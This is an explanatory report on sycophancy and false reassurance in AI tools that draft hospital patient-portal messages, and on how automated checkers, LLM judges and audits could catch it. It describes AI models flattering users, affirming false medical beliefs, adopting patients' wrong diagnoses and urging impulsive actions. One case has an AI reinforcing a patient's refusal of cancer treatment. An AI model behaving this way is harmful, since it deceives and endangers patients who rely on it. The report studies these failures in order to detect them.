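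Users' mistaken beliefs had a similar effect to sadness. When a question ended with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

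### Was it the warmth?

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether retraining had damaged the models in ways unrelated to tone, which could have explained their results. Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The training had therefore not reduced the general ability of most of the models.

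Warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

In the most informative check, the researchers retrained three of the models as "cold" versions, using the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. If retraining alone had raised the warm models' error rates, it should have raised the cold models' rates too. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth, but the comparison makes warmth the most likely cause.

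Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm without retraining them. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after retraining. But when users stated a false belief, it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama. This result is the most relevant to hospitals, which usually adjust a drafting tool by rewriting its prompt. A prompt that asks for compassion may make the model somewhat less accurate.

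These experiments all measure wrong answers to questions with one right answer. A wrong answer to an exam question can alarm a patient as easily as reassure one, so an 8.6-point increase in medical errors does not mean that false reassurance rose by the same amount.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and error go together. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so a model that learns warmth from human writing may learn evasion along with it. During earlier training, people who rated models' answers may also have rewarded kindness over correctness.

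### How preference training can reward agreement

Preference training starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

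Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from its starting point. Formally, they maximize the average reward minus β times the divergence from the original "reference" model. A small β lets the model change a lot, while a large β holds it back. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible solution:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

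Here x is the message, y is a possible answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model would write that answer, and r(x, y) is that answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r ÷ β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rearranged into a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained model and π\*. A divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two match, so the best model is π\*.

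An answer's probability is thus proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward ÷ β). When comparing two kinds of answer to the same message, Z(x) cancels out:

New odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

Suppose the dizzy woman writes that she was right to stop her pill, and the reference model agrees with her in 10% of its drafts. Agreement earns a bonus of 1, the drafts are otherwise equally good, and β is 0.5. The odds of agreeing rise by a factor of exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4, from 1 to 9 (0.11) to 0.82. The trained model therefore agrees in about 45% of drafts.

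A bonus of 1 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. A much weaker preference can have the same effect if β is smaller. If raters prefer agreement only 55% of the time, the bonus is about 0.2, and a β of 0.1 again raises agreement from 10% to about 45%. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, but the formula shows how a slight bias among raters can make a model agree much more often.

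Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training. According to the mathematical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases agreement, roughly, if among the answers the original model would write, those that endorse the user's belief tend to earn more reward. By the same analysis, training would make the model less sycophantic if raters favored corrections.

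*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that sustained strain may change which answers raters reward, whether or not those answers agree with anyone's beliefs. This would matter if hospitals tuned their tools on ratings from overworked clinicians, who might favor whichever reply is easiest to send.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, found that the updated model was sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Urging impulsive actions goes beyond agreeing with false beliefs because it can lead someone to do something dangerous.

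OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback.

An example with invented numbers, using the formula above, shows how this could happen. Suppose agreement with a false belief earns 1 point for pleasing the user and loses 1 for being inaccurate. The two cancel out, and the model keeps agreeing 10% of the time. If developers halve the penalty for inaccuracy and leave the reward for pleasing the user unchanged, agreement gains a net 0.5 points. With β at 0.5, the odds of agreement rise 2.7-fold, and the model agrees 23% of the time.

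The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

A hospital could repeat the mistake by judging drafts mainly on clinicians' ratings, such as the "thumbs down" ratings that UW Health counted when it revised its prompts. A clinician who has checked the patient's chart can give a much better-informed rating than a ChatGPT user, but a quick thumbs-up doesn't show whether the clinician checked the chart.

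### Patients who insist on the wrong diagnosis

Several experiments have tested whether models agree with mistaken patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 1,391 cases from medical exam questions and case reports and rewrote them in the first person. Nine models read each case and listed their five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted over three turns on having a particular condition. Because the patient added no new symptoms, the researchers counted any move toward the patient's belief as sycophancy.

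The patient's false belief could be a near miss, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or an invented illness such as "Avernex syndrome". On average, models adopted the false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a near miss. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, adopting near misses 10.7% and 15.7% of the time. Sonnet never accepted an invented disease, Luna did in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, did in half.

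When patients expressed mild doubt without suggesting an alternative, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. This suggests that the models were often responding to disagreement itself.

The researchers also varied how the patient argued. Patients who said they had a rare disease and that doctors had long dismissed them got models to adopt their belief 43.0% of the time. Another character, the "Diagnosis Avoider", feared what the model's diagnosis would mean and pushed for a more acceptable one. The avoider argued for the same range of conditions as the other characters, so the "acceptable" disease could be as serious as the real one, even though this character resembles a patient asking for false reassurance.

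Agreement can also harm a patient without soothing them. Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukemia whose AI reinforced his fear, convincing him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. He refused the treatment, relented too late, and died of the cancer.

### When the false claim comes first

The dizzy woman writes once and waits for an answer rather than arguing with the model over several turns. In August 2026, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested both single messages and longer exchanges in *Why LLMs Give In*. They paired each of 500 medical questions with a false claim and put them to five models that hospitals could run on their own computers. The claim came with the question in some trials, while in others the user raised it only after the model had answered correctly.

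Across 1.2 million trials by Ping and colleagues, models endorsed 2.53% of false claims that came with the question and 6.99% of those that users raised afterward. The rate was 2.01% when users presented themselves as laypeople and made the claim at the start, the closest match to a patient's first portal message. This is much lower than the 23.2% that Manoranjan and colleagues found, but the questions were simpler and the user did not keep insisting. Ping and colleagues cite an earlier test, SycEval, which found more sycophancy when the claim came first, so a single message may be less safe than their result suggests.

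When users challenged an answer, claiming to be a physician rather than a layperson raised the odds of agreement 2.62-fold. If a mistaken clinician tells a drafting tool to revise its text, the tool may therefore be more likely to defer to them than to the patient.

Placing the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced agreement from 3.73% to 1.34% when the claim came first, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the user objected later. A drafting tool that receives facts from the chart has a similar advantage only if the chart contains the relevant fact, which it would not if, for example, nobody had recorded that the patient fainted.

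Sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. Models endorsed false claims in 16.6% of trials about how common a disease is, who gets it and what raises the risk, compared with 1.8% of trials about general descriptions and prognosis. So in a message such as "This is very common and usually settles", a model might be more likely to get "very common" wrong than "usually settles". But these questions were about diseases in general, and a model that states the usual outlook correctly can still be wrong about a particular woman's.

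### False premises in letters and questions

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to write a persuasive letter warning people that a brand-name medicine had new side effects and telling them to take the generic version instead. The two were the same drug. An earlier study had shown that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the information needed to spot the flaw in the request.

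GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, Llama3-8B for 47 and Llama3-70B for 29. Telling the models they could refuse and reminding them to recall the facts greatly reduced compliance, but the drafting tools in hospitals may not have such instructions. This experiment is closer to drafting than the diagnostic tests are, because the model wrote a message for other people to read. A hurried clinician who typed the wrong drug name into a request might get a fluent letter back rather than a correction.

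Patients' questions can also take a false belief for granted. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compiled 585 such questions in *Cancer-Myth*, and cancer physicians checked them. In one, a patient who had chemotherapy for breast cancer five years ago asks when the resulting knee pain will end. Chemotherapy may not be the cause, so a reply that says such pain usually fades would give unwarranted reassurance about an unexplained symptom. In another, a woman without symptoms has decided to skip cervical screening, and her relative asks which other tests she could focus on. A model that simply lists some tests validates a risky decision.

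In the first round of tests, no model fully corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions, and GPT-4o corrected only 5.8%. In a later version of the study, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and still no model corrected more than 43%. The researchers built the collection from questions that models had already failed, so these figures don't show how often models miss false assumptions in ordinary messages.

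In a preliminary study, physicians rated GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 25 real cancer questions 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for answers from licensed social workers. But the same model corrected only 15.4% of the false assumptions in the main test. A reviewer who finds a draft's facts correct can still miss that it accepts a patient's false assumption.

The table sets out what each experiment measured.

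| Experiment | What the user supplied | Failure it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A question, sometimes with a mistaken belief or an emotion | Wrong answers and agreement with false beliefs |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | A wrong diagnosis, repeated over three turns | Agreement with a false belief |
| Ping and colleagues | A false medical claim | Agreement with a false belief |
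| Chen and colleagues | A request for a letter based on a false premise | Compliance with an illogical request |
| Zhu and colleagues | A question that assumed something false | Failure to correct a false belief, including some about risky acts or unexplained symptoms |

None of the five studies measured unwarranted reassurance separately. Agreement is a poor proxy for it, because the effect of agreeing depends on what the patient already believes. A model that agrees with everyone would calm a patient who thinks her blackouts are harmless and frighten one who thinks his headache is caused by a tumor.

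Even true reassurance can be unhelpful. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* considers a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. It argues that a model may list unlikely routes of infection and add soothing language, which accommodates the fear that treatment is meant to challenge. The paper does not measure this effect, and its argument concerns patients who are more worried than the facts warrant. A drafting tool that never reassured anyone would fail other patients, including those who only need to hear that a test result is normal.

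### Evidence on manipulation

These medical tests did not measure manipulation, which exploits emotion or trust instead of giving reasons. A grader who checks answers against the correct diagnosis would not flag "The doctor would hate to see you give up now", because it contains no medical error. The drug letters were designed to persuade, but they gave readers a false reason to switch medicines, which is closer to deception than to manipulation.

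The concern about manipulation is greatest for chatbots that people use for company. Ibrahim and colleagues note that Replika and Character.AI design their models for friendship and romantic intimacy, and expect many developers of such apps to use training methods like the ones they tested. But they counted factual errors and did not test whether a chatbot pressured anyone. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o urged impulsive actions, a form of emotional influence in a real product, but did not report how often this happened.

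Manoranjan and colleagues cite a study in which warning people about sycophantic AI changed how they saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. If patients respond the same way, a hospital's notice that AI drafted a message may make them think less of the message without reducing its influence on them.

None of this evidence concerns clinicians' messages, where manipulation might look different. A companion app benefits when users keep talking, but a busy clinic might want patients to write less. A drafting tool adjusted to reduce follow-up messages could learn to soothe patients so that they don't write back.

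### From direct chats to drafts for clinicians

In all these experiments, the model answered the user directly. In a drafting tool, the clinician is the user and the patient's words are part of the input. If models agree with people mainly because agreement wins approval, drafts might be less sycophantic toward the patient, who doesn't rate them.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models multiple-choice questions along with a user's claim that supported a wrong answer. Sometimes they told the model that the user would see its answer, and sometimes that only a private grader would. The user's claim swayed the models about equally in both cases.

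The models also followed false claims from other sources, and a source described as reliable swayed them more than the user did. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy occurs largely because models give unsupported statements too much weight as evidence. A patient's mistaken belief could therefore affect a draft even though the patient is not the user. The effect may be somewhat weaker, since models followed an unsupported claim less often when it came from a neutral third party than when it came from the user.

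Drafts differ from chats in other ways that could raise or lower the risk. The prompt may ask for compassion, which can reduce accuracy, but it may also include facts from the chart that contradict the patient. The patient can't argue with the model before the clinician sees the draft. The clinician may then correct it, although most physicians in the MedStar experiment missed each planted error.

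The error rates are also hard to apply to portal messages because they depend so much on the setup. If 100 portal messages contained a mistaken medical belief, two drafts would endorse the mistake at the 2% rate for laypeople who make a false claim in their first message, and 32 would at the 32% rate for patients who insist on a near-miss diagnosis. The 2% rate comes from the situation more like portal messaging, but neither experiment used real portal messages or a clinical drafting tool.

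### What holds for newer models

The evidence that warmth itself causes errors comes from older models, the best known being GPT-4o. The drug letters also come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models may do better on both tests.

Agreement with false beliefs has lasted longer and was still measurable in Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were current free models when Manoranjan and colleagues tested them. Both almost always rejected invented diseases, clearly more often than the weaker models did. But on the exam cases, each lost about 12 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy after a patient argued for a diagnosis that was close but wrong. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results in either direction.

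A model that scores well on one test may not score well on another. Sonnet 5 was the least sycophantic of the nine models in the diagnosis test, but in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues it adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Opus 5. Half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct, so some of Sonnet's changes were improvements. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 27%.

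A hospital that chose Opus 5 because it resists agreeing with mistaken patients might therefore get a model that also resists good corrections. If the dizzy woman's chart showed a dangerously slow pulse, a useful drafting tool would have to give that reading more weight than its own first guess or her belief that the pill was the cause.

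## Tests of automated checking and human auditing

Clinicians miss many faults in drafts, and better models won't remove all of them. A hospital could add software that examines each draft before anyone opens it, or have people audit a sample of messages afterward. Researchers have tested several automated checks, but few of the tests count false reassurance separately from other errors.

### Stanford's error checker

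A guardrail is an automated check run on a draft before a clinician or patient sees it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from messages in Stanford's Epic system from October 2024 to January 2025. Removing duplicates and incomplete records left 146,681 triplets, each containing a patient's message, the AI's draft and the clinician's reply.

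They also needed an error taxonomy, a fixed list of error types. Physicians and researchers drew up 37 codes. OpenAI's o3-mini model then labeled 1,000 triplets and proposed 13 more codes where the existing ones didn't fit. A physician reviewed the codes, and the team reorganized the list. The final taxonomy has 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, bias and stigmatization, privacy and security, and accessibility.

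To check a draft, the software searches Stanford's archive for up to five similar messages to the same physician, department and specialty, and retrieves the replies clinicians wrote. It measures similarity by comparing sets of 768 numbers that represent each message's meaning. A language model then reads the new message, the draft, the past exchanges and chart information, and decides whether the draft contains an error. If it finds one, the model receives the taxonomy and assigns codes, with a reason and a confidence score.

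The past exchanges show the model how a particular clinic works. If a physician usually asks patients with a certain complaint to come in, a draft that suggests home remedies will stand out. But past replies show what clinicians did, which may not be what they should have done. Only 3% of the replies that Dartmouth's clinicians actually sent contained safety-net advice. If Stanford's replies are similar, five examples without such advice could make its absence from a draft look normal.

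A physician labeled the errors in 100 drafts, and the researchers compared these labels with the checker's, both with and without the past exchanges.

| | Checker without past exchanges | Checker with past exchanges | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with at least one error | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Drafts with a clinical reasoning error | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Drafts with a communication error | 37 | 32 | 16 |
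| Exact agreement with the physician's codes | 33% | 50% | |
| F1 score | 0.26 | 0.50 | |
| Sensitivity | 29% | 58% | |
| Specificity | 97% | 98% | |

Sensitivity is the share of the physician's error labels that the checker also assigned. Specificity is the share of labels the physician did not assign that the checker did not assign either. The F1 score combines precision and recall with the same formula as Dartmouth's edit-F1.

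The past exchanges clearly helped, but 50% agreement is limited evidence that the checker can find errors, because it includes drafts in which neither the checker nor the physician found any. The physician found no error in 43 drafts, so these could account for as many as 43 of the 50 agreements. Even if all 36 drafts that the enhanced checker flagged contained errors, it did not flag at least 21 of the 57 that the physician faulted.

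The checker also found twice as many drafts with communication errors as the physician did, but a third fewer with errors of clinical reasoning. Catching false reassurance requires the opposite pattern, because such reassurance is usually well worded but medically wrong.

The checker's sensitivity in daily use is probably below 58%, because the test sample underrepresented unflagged drafts, where missed errors are found. Chen and colleagues chose the 100 drafts so that the software had flagged about half of them, whereas the enhanced checker flagged only 20% of the larger set. They also acknowledge that they relied on a single physician, and another might have chosen different codes.

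### An error code for too little sympathy

"Lack of Empathy" is one of Stanford's 59 codes. The published paper names only some of the others, and none of those is for excessive or false reassurance. The closest are "Missed Escalation of Care", "Missed Safety Net Instructions" and "Omitted Differential Diagnosis", which could flag a falsely reassuring draft for what it leaves out.

Those codes would probably catch the draft to the dizzy woman, which lacked safety-net advice. They would be less useful for a draft that told a patient there was nothing to worry about and then listed the usual warning signs, because the reassurance might be unjustified even if the list was complete.

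A hospital that tracked the named codes could count its cold drafts but not its falsely comforting ones. This gap matters more if the results shape later drafts. Chen and colleagues currently intend the checker for human review, but eventually want to send its findings directly to the model that writes the drafts. If those findings flagged coldness but never unjustified comfort, they could push the model to add more comfort. Stanford could reduce this risk by adding a code for comforting statements that the patient's message and chart don't support.

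### Errors in the drafts clinicians used

The Stanford researchers then ran the enhanced checker on 1,570 drafts and compared those that clinicians had used with those they had discarded. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. Used drafts were less likely to answer the question incompletely, contain another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name. This suggests clinicians reject many visibly bad drafts.

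The used drafts had fewer errors overall, but a few subtler errors were slightly more common in them. Missed escalation of care was more common by 1.1 percentage points and missing safety-net advice by 0.4 points. Both are errors of omission, like the omitted mention of ketoacidosis that most of MedStar's physicians failed to notice.

The evidence for this pattern is very weak. Clinicians used only 132 of the drafts, so a single draft changes a rate by about 0.8 percentage points, and the differences amount to one or two drafts at most. The labels also came from the checker, which had found fewer reasoning errors than the physician did in the 100 drafts. The checker graded the model's drafts rather than the messages clinicians sent, and clinicians may have added safety-net advice where a draft had none.

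### Schemes that name false reassurance

At least two small projects have a category for unjustified comfort. In *Language-Level Safety Risk in AI-Generated Patient-Facing Messages* (Tallman, 2026), one nurse practitioner reviewed 200 simulated messages written by GPT-4. The most common problem was "overconfidence/false reassurance", which appeared in 24 messages.

That figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often false reassurance occurs, because the study's counts are inconsistent. It reports 102 flagged messages, but the four risk categories cover 63 at most. It classes 80 messages as needing a block or a rewrite, but assigns those actions to only 40. The study also defines false reassurance narrowly, as absolutist language such as "You will be fine", so it might not count "this usually settles".

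*MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) defines "unsafe discharge reassurance" by the patient's condition, as reassurance given despite unresolved red flags. The most serious grade on its five-level scale includes false reassurance. The prompts leave out facts such as vital signs, so a safe model has to identify what is missing before offering reassurance. An audit could use the benchmark's definition, but not derive an error rate from it, because it has only 44 synthetic cases and one reviewer.

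Larger tests tend to count false reassurance as part of a broader safety score. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that deal directly with patients, lists false reassurance that delays care among the harms its safety measure is meant to detect. The agents' pass rates on clinical safety ranged from 56% to 99%. Agents could also fail for other reasons, such as leaving out crisis resources, so these rates don't show how often they gave false reassurance.

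### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known test of free-form health answers. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion adds or subtracts points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and a language model, GPT-4.1, is used to check which criteria an answer meets.

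This design can catch false reassurance, because a physician can write a criterion for a particular patient. For example, a rubric could deduct eight points for telling a man with a fever after surgery that he is healing well. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, and 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria it used described content to avoid. But a rubric penalizes only the mistakes its writer thought of. Points for clear, complete information can also offset the eight lost to a dangerous sentence, so a hospital would need to see the results for reassurance separately from the total.

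Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 physician grades on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most on criteria about seeking more context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), the criteria that matter most for false reassurance.

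GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with an F1 score of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check and got 0.707. The automated grader is therefore consistent, but physicians' disagreement with one another limits how much anyone can trust its grade on a single answer.

Some of that disagreement might be avoidable. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that graders would disagree, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Auditors who can see a patient's chart may therefore agree more often than graders who see only a conversation, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

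HealthBench's conversations are largely model-generated, while *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test, uses 2,500 cases drawn from real practice. Each case has 30 criteria, and two models grade the answers. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians on this test even when the physicians had unlimited time and internet access.

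*Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional against medical guidelines. After excluding 150 criteria as non-clinical, including those about formatting and seeking context, it found that guidelines supported about 89% of the clinical ones. But seeking context can be the most important clinical part of a reply to a patient with a new symptom.

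A high score on these tests shows that a model usually gives good answers, but not whether the comfort it offers depends on the facts. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI agent hands over to a human when it should, using pairs of cases with a controlled change between them. A hospital could test reassurance the same way, by giving its drafting tool the same patient message with and without a mention of fever and counting how often the comforting sentence stayed the same.

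### Whether a language model can judge comfort

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or labels text written by another model or a person. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of such judges. Where researchers compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially by task.

LLM judges do well when a question has a settled answer. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that one at the Mayo Clinic agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges in which patients asked an AI assistant about their surgery or procedure. Comforting language is harder to grade because the judge has to decide whether the patient's condition justifies a sentence, however kind it sounds.

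Automated judges may give warmth too much credit. In one comparison from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters found one of two replies warmer, but four preferred the other, more direct reply. Of 21 language models, 15 preferred the warmer reply. That reply was also longer and more detailed, and a single comparison proves little. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, describes an automated judge that gave full marks to polite, positive replies that human raters assessed very differently.

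*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests language models used as judges for 12 biases, including those related to sycophancy and to positive or negative sentiment, and finds that even strong judges remain prone to several. Li and colleagues add that judges may favor longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. They recommend hiding which model wrote each answer, shuffling the order of the answers, controlling for length, and combining several judgments.

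In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts and several language models rated 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions. The median chance-corrected agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60, about as high as the experts' agreement with one another.

Gemini's agreement with the experts was highest (0.86) on whether the supporter asked questions and encouraged the other person to say more. It was lowest (0.17) on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, where agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. A soothing "don't worry" can be dismissive, so this weakness could affect an audit of reassurance.

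Judges can also mistake evasion for good practice. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressured AI models, and a panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether the models had given in. But the clinicians thought the models had avoided the issue in 5% and 11% of conversations, a label the panel never used. Such a panel might approve a draft that soothes a patient without answering the question.

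In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts agreed well on how far a reply soothed the user (0.80) but much less on how far it endorsed what the user said (0.40). An automated judge can't reliably assess a sentence like "you did the right thing" until the people who check its work agree on what counts as endorsement.

*Artificial Authority* summarizes a study in which models rated the relationship between counselors and clients. Detailed scoring guidelines raised the models' average correlation with human ratings by about 24%, but the best model's correlation was still only about 0.50. *AI Consilium* (2026) advises comparing an automated judge with physicians on each criterion separately, because a judge that is good at spotting incomplete answers may be poor at judging safety.

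Lay raters are no substitute for physicians in tests of an automated judge. Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, so a judge tuned to match crowdworkers could overrate comfort.

None of these studies tested whether a judge with access to a patient's chart can tell justified from false reassurance. For now, hospitals could reasonably use a judge to mark comforting sentences and find drafts that explain a symptom without asking anything. A clinician would then decide whether the comfort was justified.

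### An audit for false reassurance

The following procedure combines methods from these studies, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Take an invented case. A man writes that the wound from his hernia operation nine days ago has turned red and that he feels hot. The draft reads:

> I'm sorry this is worrying you. Some redness is normal, and your surgeon was happy with the wound. You did well to keep it covered.

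The auditor begins by extracting every comforting statement, including those that look like plain information. The check Luo and colleagues tested discarded emotional support before looking for errors, so it let "don't worry" through. It is better to extract too much at this stage and discard the harmless sentences later.

Next, the auditor sorts the statements into the same four types as in the draft to the dizzy woman.

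| Type | Statement in the draft | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | "I'm sorry this is worrying you" | Whether it suits the message and doesn't take the place of an answer |
| Prognosis | "Some redness is normal" | His temperature, when the redness began, whether it is spreading, and his risk of infection |
| Claim about care | "Your surgeon was happy with the wound" | The surgeon's notes and their dates |
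| Endorsement | "You did well to keep it covered" | The instructions he received when he left the hospital |

The auditor then compares each statement with the chart and records whether the chart supports it, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. The auditor also has to consider dates. If the surgeon saw a clean wound on day two and the redness began on day eight, the sentence about the surgeon is true but no longer a reason to be calm. The chart will probably leave many comforting statements unsettled. The auditor should count these as unsupported if the draft presents them as fact without asking for more information.

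Auditors check for omissions in a separate step. Before seeing the draft, a clinician auditor reads the man's message and chart and lists what a safe reply must ask or warn about, such as his temperature and any spreading redness. The auditor then compares the draft with the list. Writing the list first helps the auditor avoid anchoring on the draft, as the reviewer may have done.

Auditors should grade both the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent. The draft grades show how often the model gives false reassurance, and the difference between the two sets of grades shows how much reviewers correct. Auditors should also grade some replies that clinicians wrote without AI, which would show whether the drafts make false reassurance more or less common. Two auditors should grade each message independently, without knowing who wrote it, and the hospital should report how often they agree.

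Auditors should grade the message before learning what happened to the patient. If the patient turned out to have a serious infection, almost any calm sentence would look careless in hindsight. The outcome is still worth recording afterward, to see whether patients who received false reassurance sought help later than others.

Finally, the hospital has to choose which messages to audit. Most false reassurance is probably in replies about new or worsening symptoms, so auditors should spend more time on these than on replies about refills and appointments. They also need to check a random sample of the messages considered safe, and of the drafts a checker has passed, to find problems that were missed.

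### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 drafts and 1% of them, or 100, are falsely reassuring. A checker with 58% sensitivity would catch 58 and miss 42. With 98% specificity, it would also wrongly flag 198 of the other 9,900 drafts.

The checker would therefore flag 256 drafts, and only 58 of them (23%) would be falsely reassuring. At three minutes each, a clinician could read all 256 in about 13 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000 drafts. That may be a good use of time, but reviewers might learn to dismiss the flags because most would be false.

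A better drafting model would make that problem worse. If only 0.1% of drafts were falsely reassuring, the same checker would catch about six of the ten such drafts in every 10,000 and raise about 200 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 35 would be real.

The hospital could make the checker more sensitive, but it would then raise more false alarms. If the checker's sensitivity rose to 80% and its specificity fell to 95%, it would catch 80 of the 100 falsely reassuring drafts and raise 495 false alarms. Whether 22 more catches are worth 297 more false alarms depends on how dangerous the missed drafts are and whether anyone has time to read the extra flagged drafts carefully.

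These figures use Stanford's sensitivity and specificity, which are averages over many kinds of error. A checker could perform much better or worse on false reassurance alone. The count of 198 false alarms also depends on the software raising an alarm for only one type of error. When Stanford's enhanced checker applied all its codes to 100 drafts, it assigned 75 labels that the physician had not.

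Audits can also miss rare errors. If auditors read 300 randomly chosen messages and find no false reassurance, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of finding none is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, finding no cases in *n* messages rules out rates above roughly 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence.

Drafts that a checker has passed are even harder to audit. In the first example, the 9,744 unflagged drafts include 42 missed cases. A random sample of 300 unflagged drafts would contain one or two missed cases on average, and would have a 27% chance of containing none.

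Auditors find more cases when they sample by risk. A random sample of 300 of the 10,000 drafts would include about three of the 100 falsely reassuring ones. If 60 of those 100 were among 1,000 drafts about new symptoms, auditors who read 200 symptom drafts and 100 others would expect to find about 12 among the symptom drafts and probably none among the rest.

The hospital could not report 12 out of 300, or 4%, as its overall rate because it had deliberately oversampled the riskiest drafts. Weighting each group by its share of all drafts gives 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0%, or 0.6%. This is below the true rate of 1%, since finding none among 100 low-risk drafts is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3% in that group. Reporting the two groups separately would be more informative.

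### Who could run the audit

A hospital has most of the records needed for an audit, including the patient's message, the draft, the reply, the chart and later visits to its own clinics. It can also ask the reviewer what happened by telephone. But its auditors may be judging colleagues, and if they find false reassurance, the hospital may have to tell patients about it.

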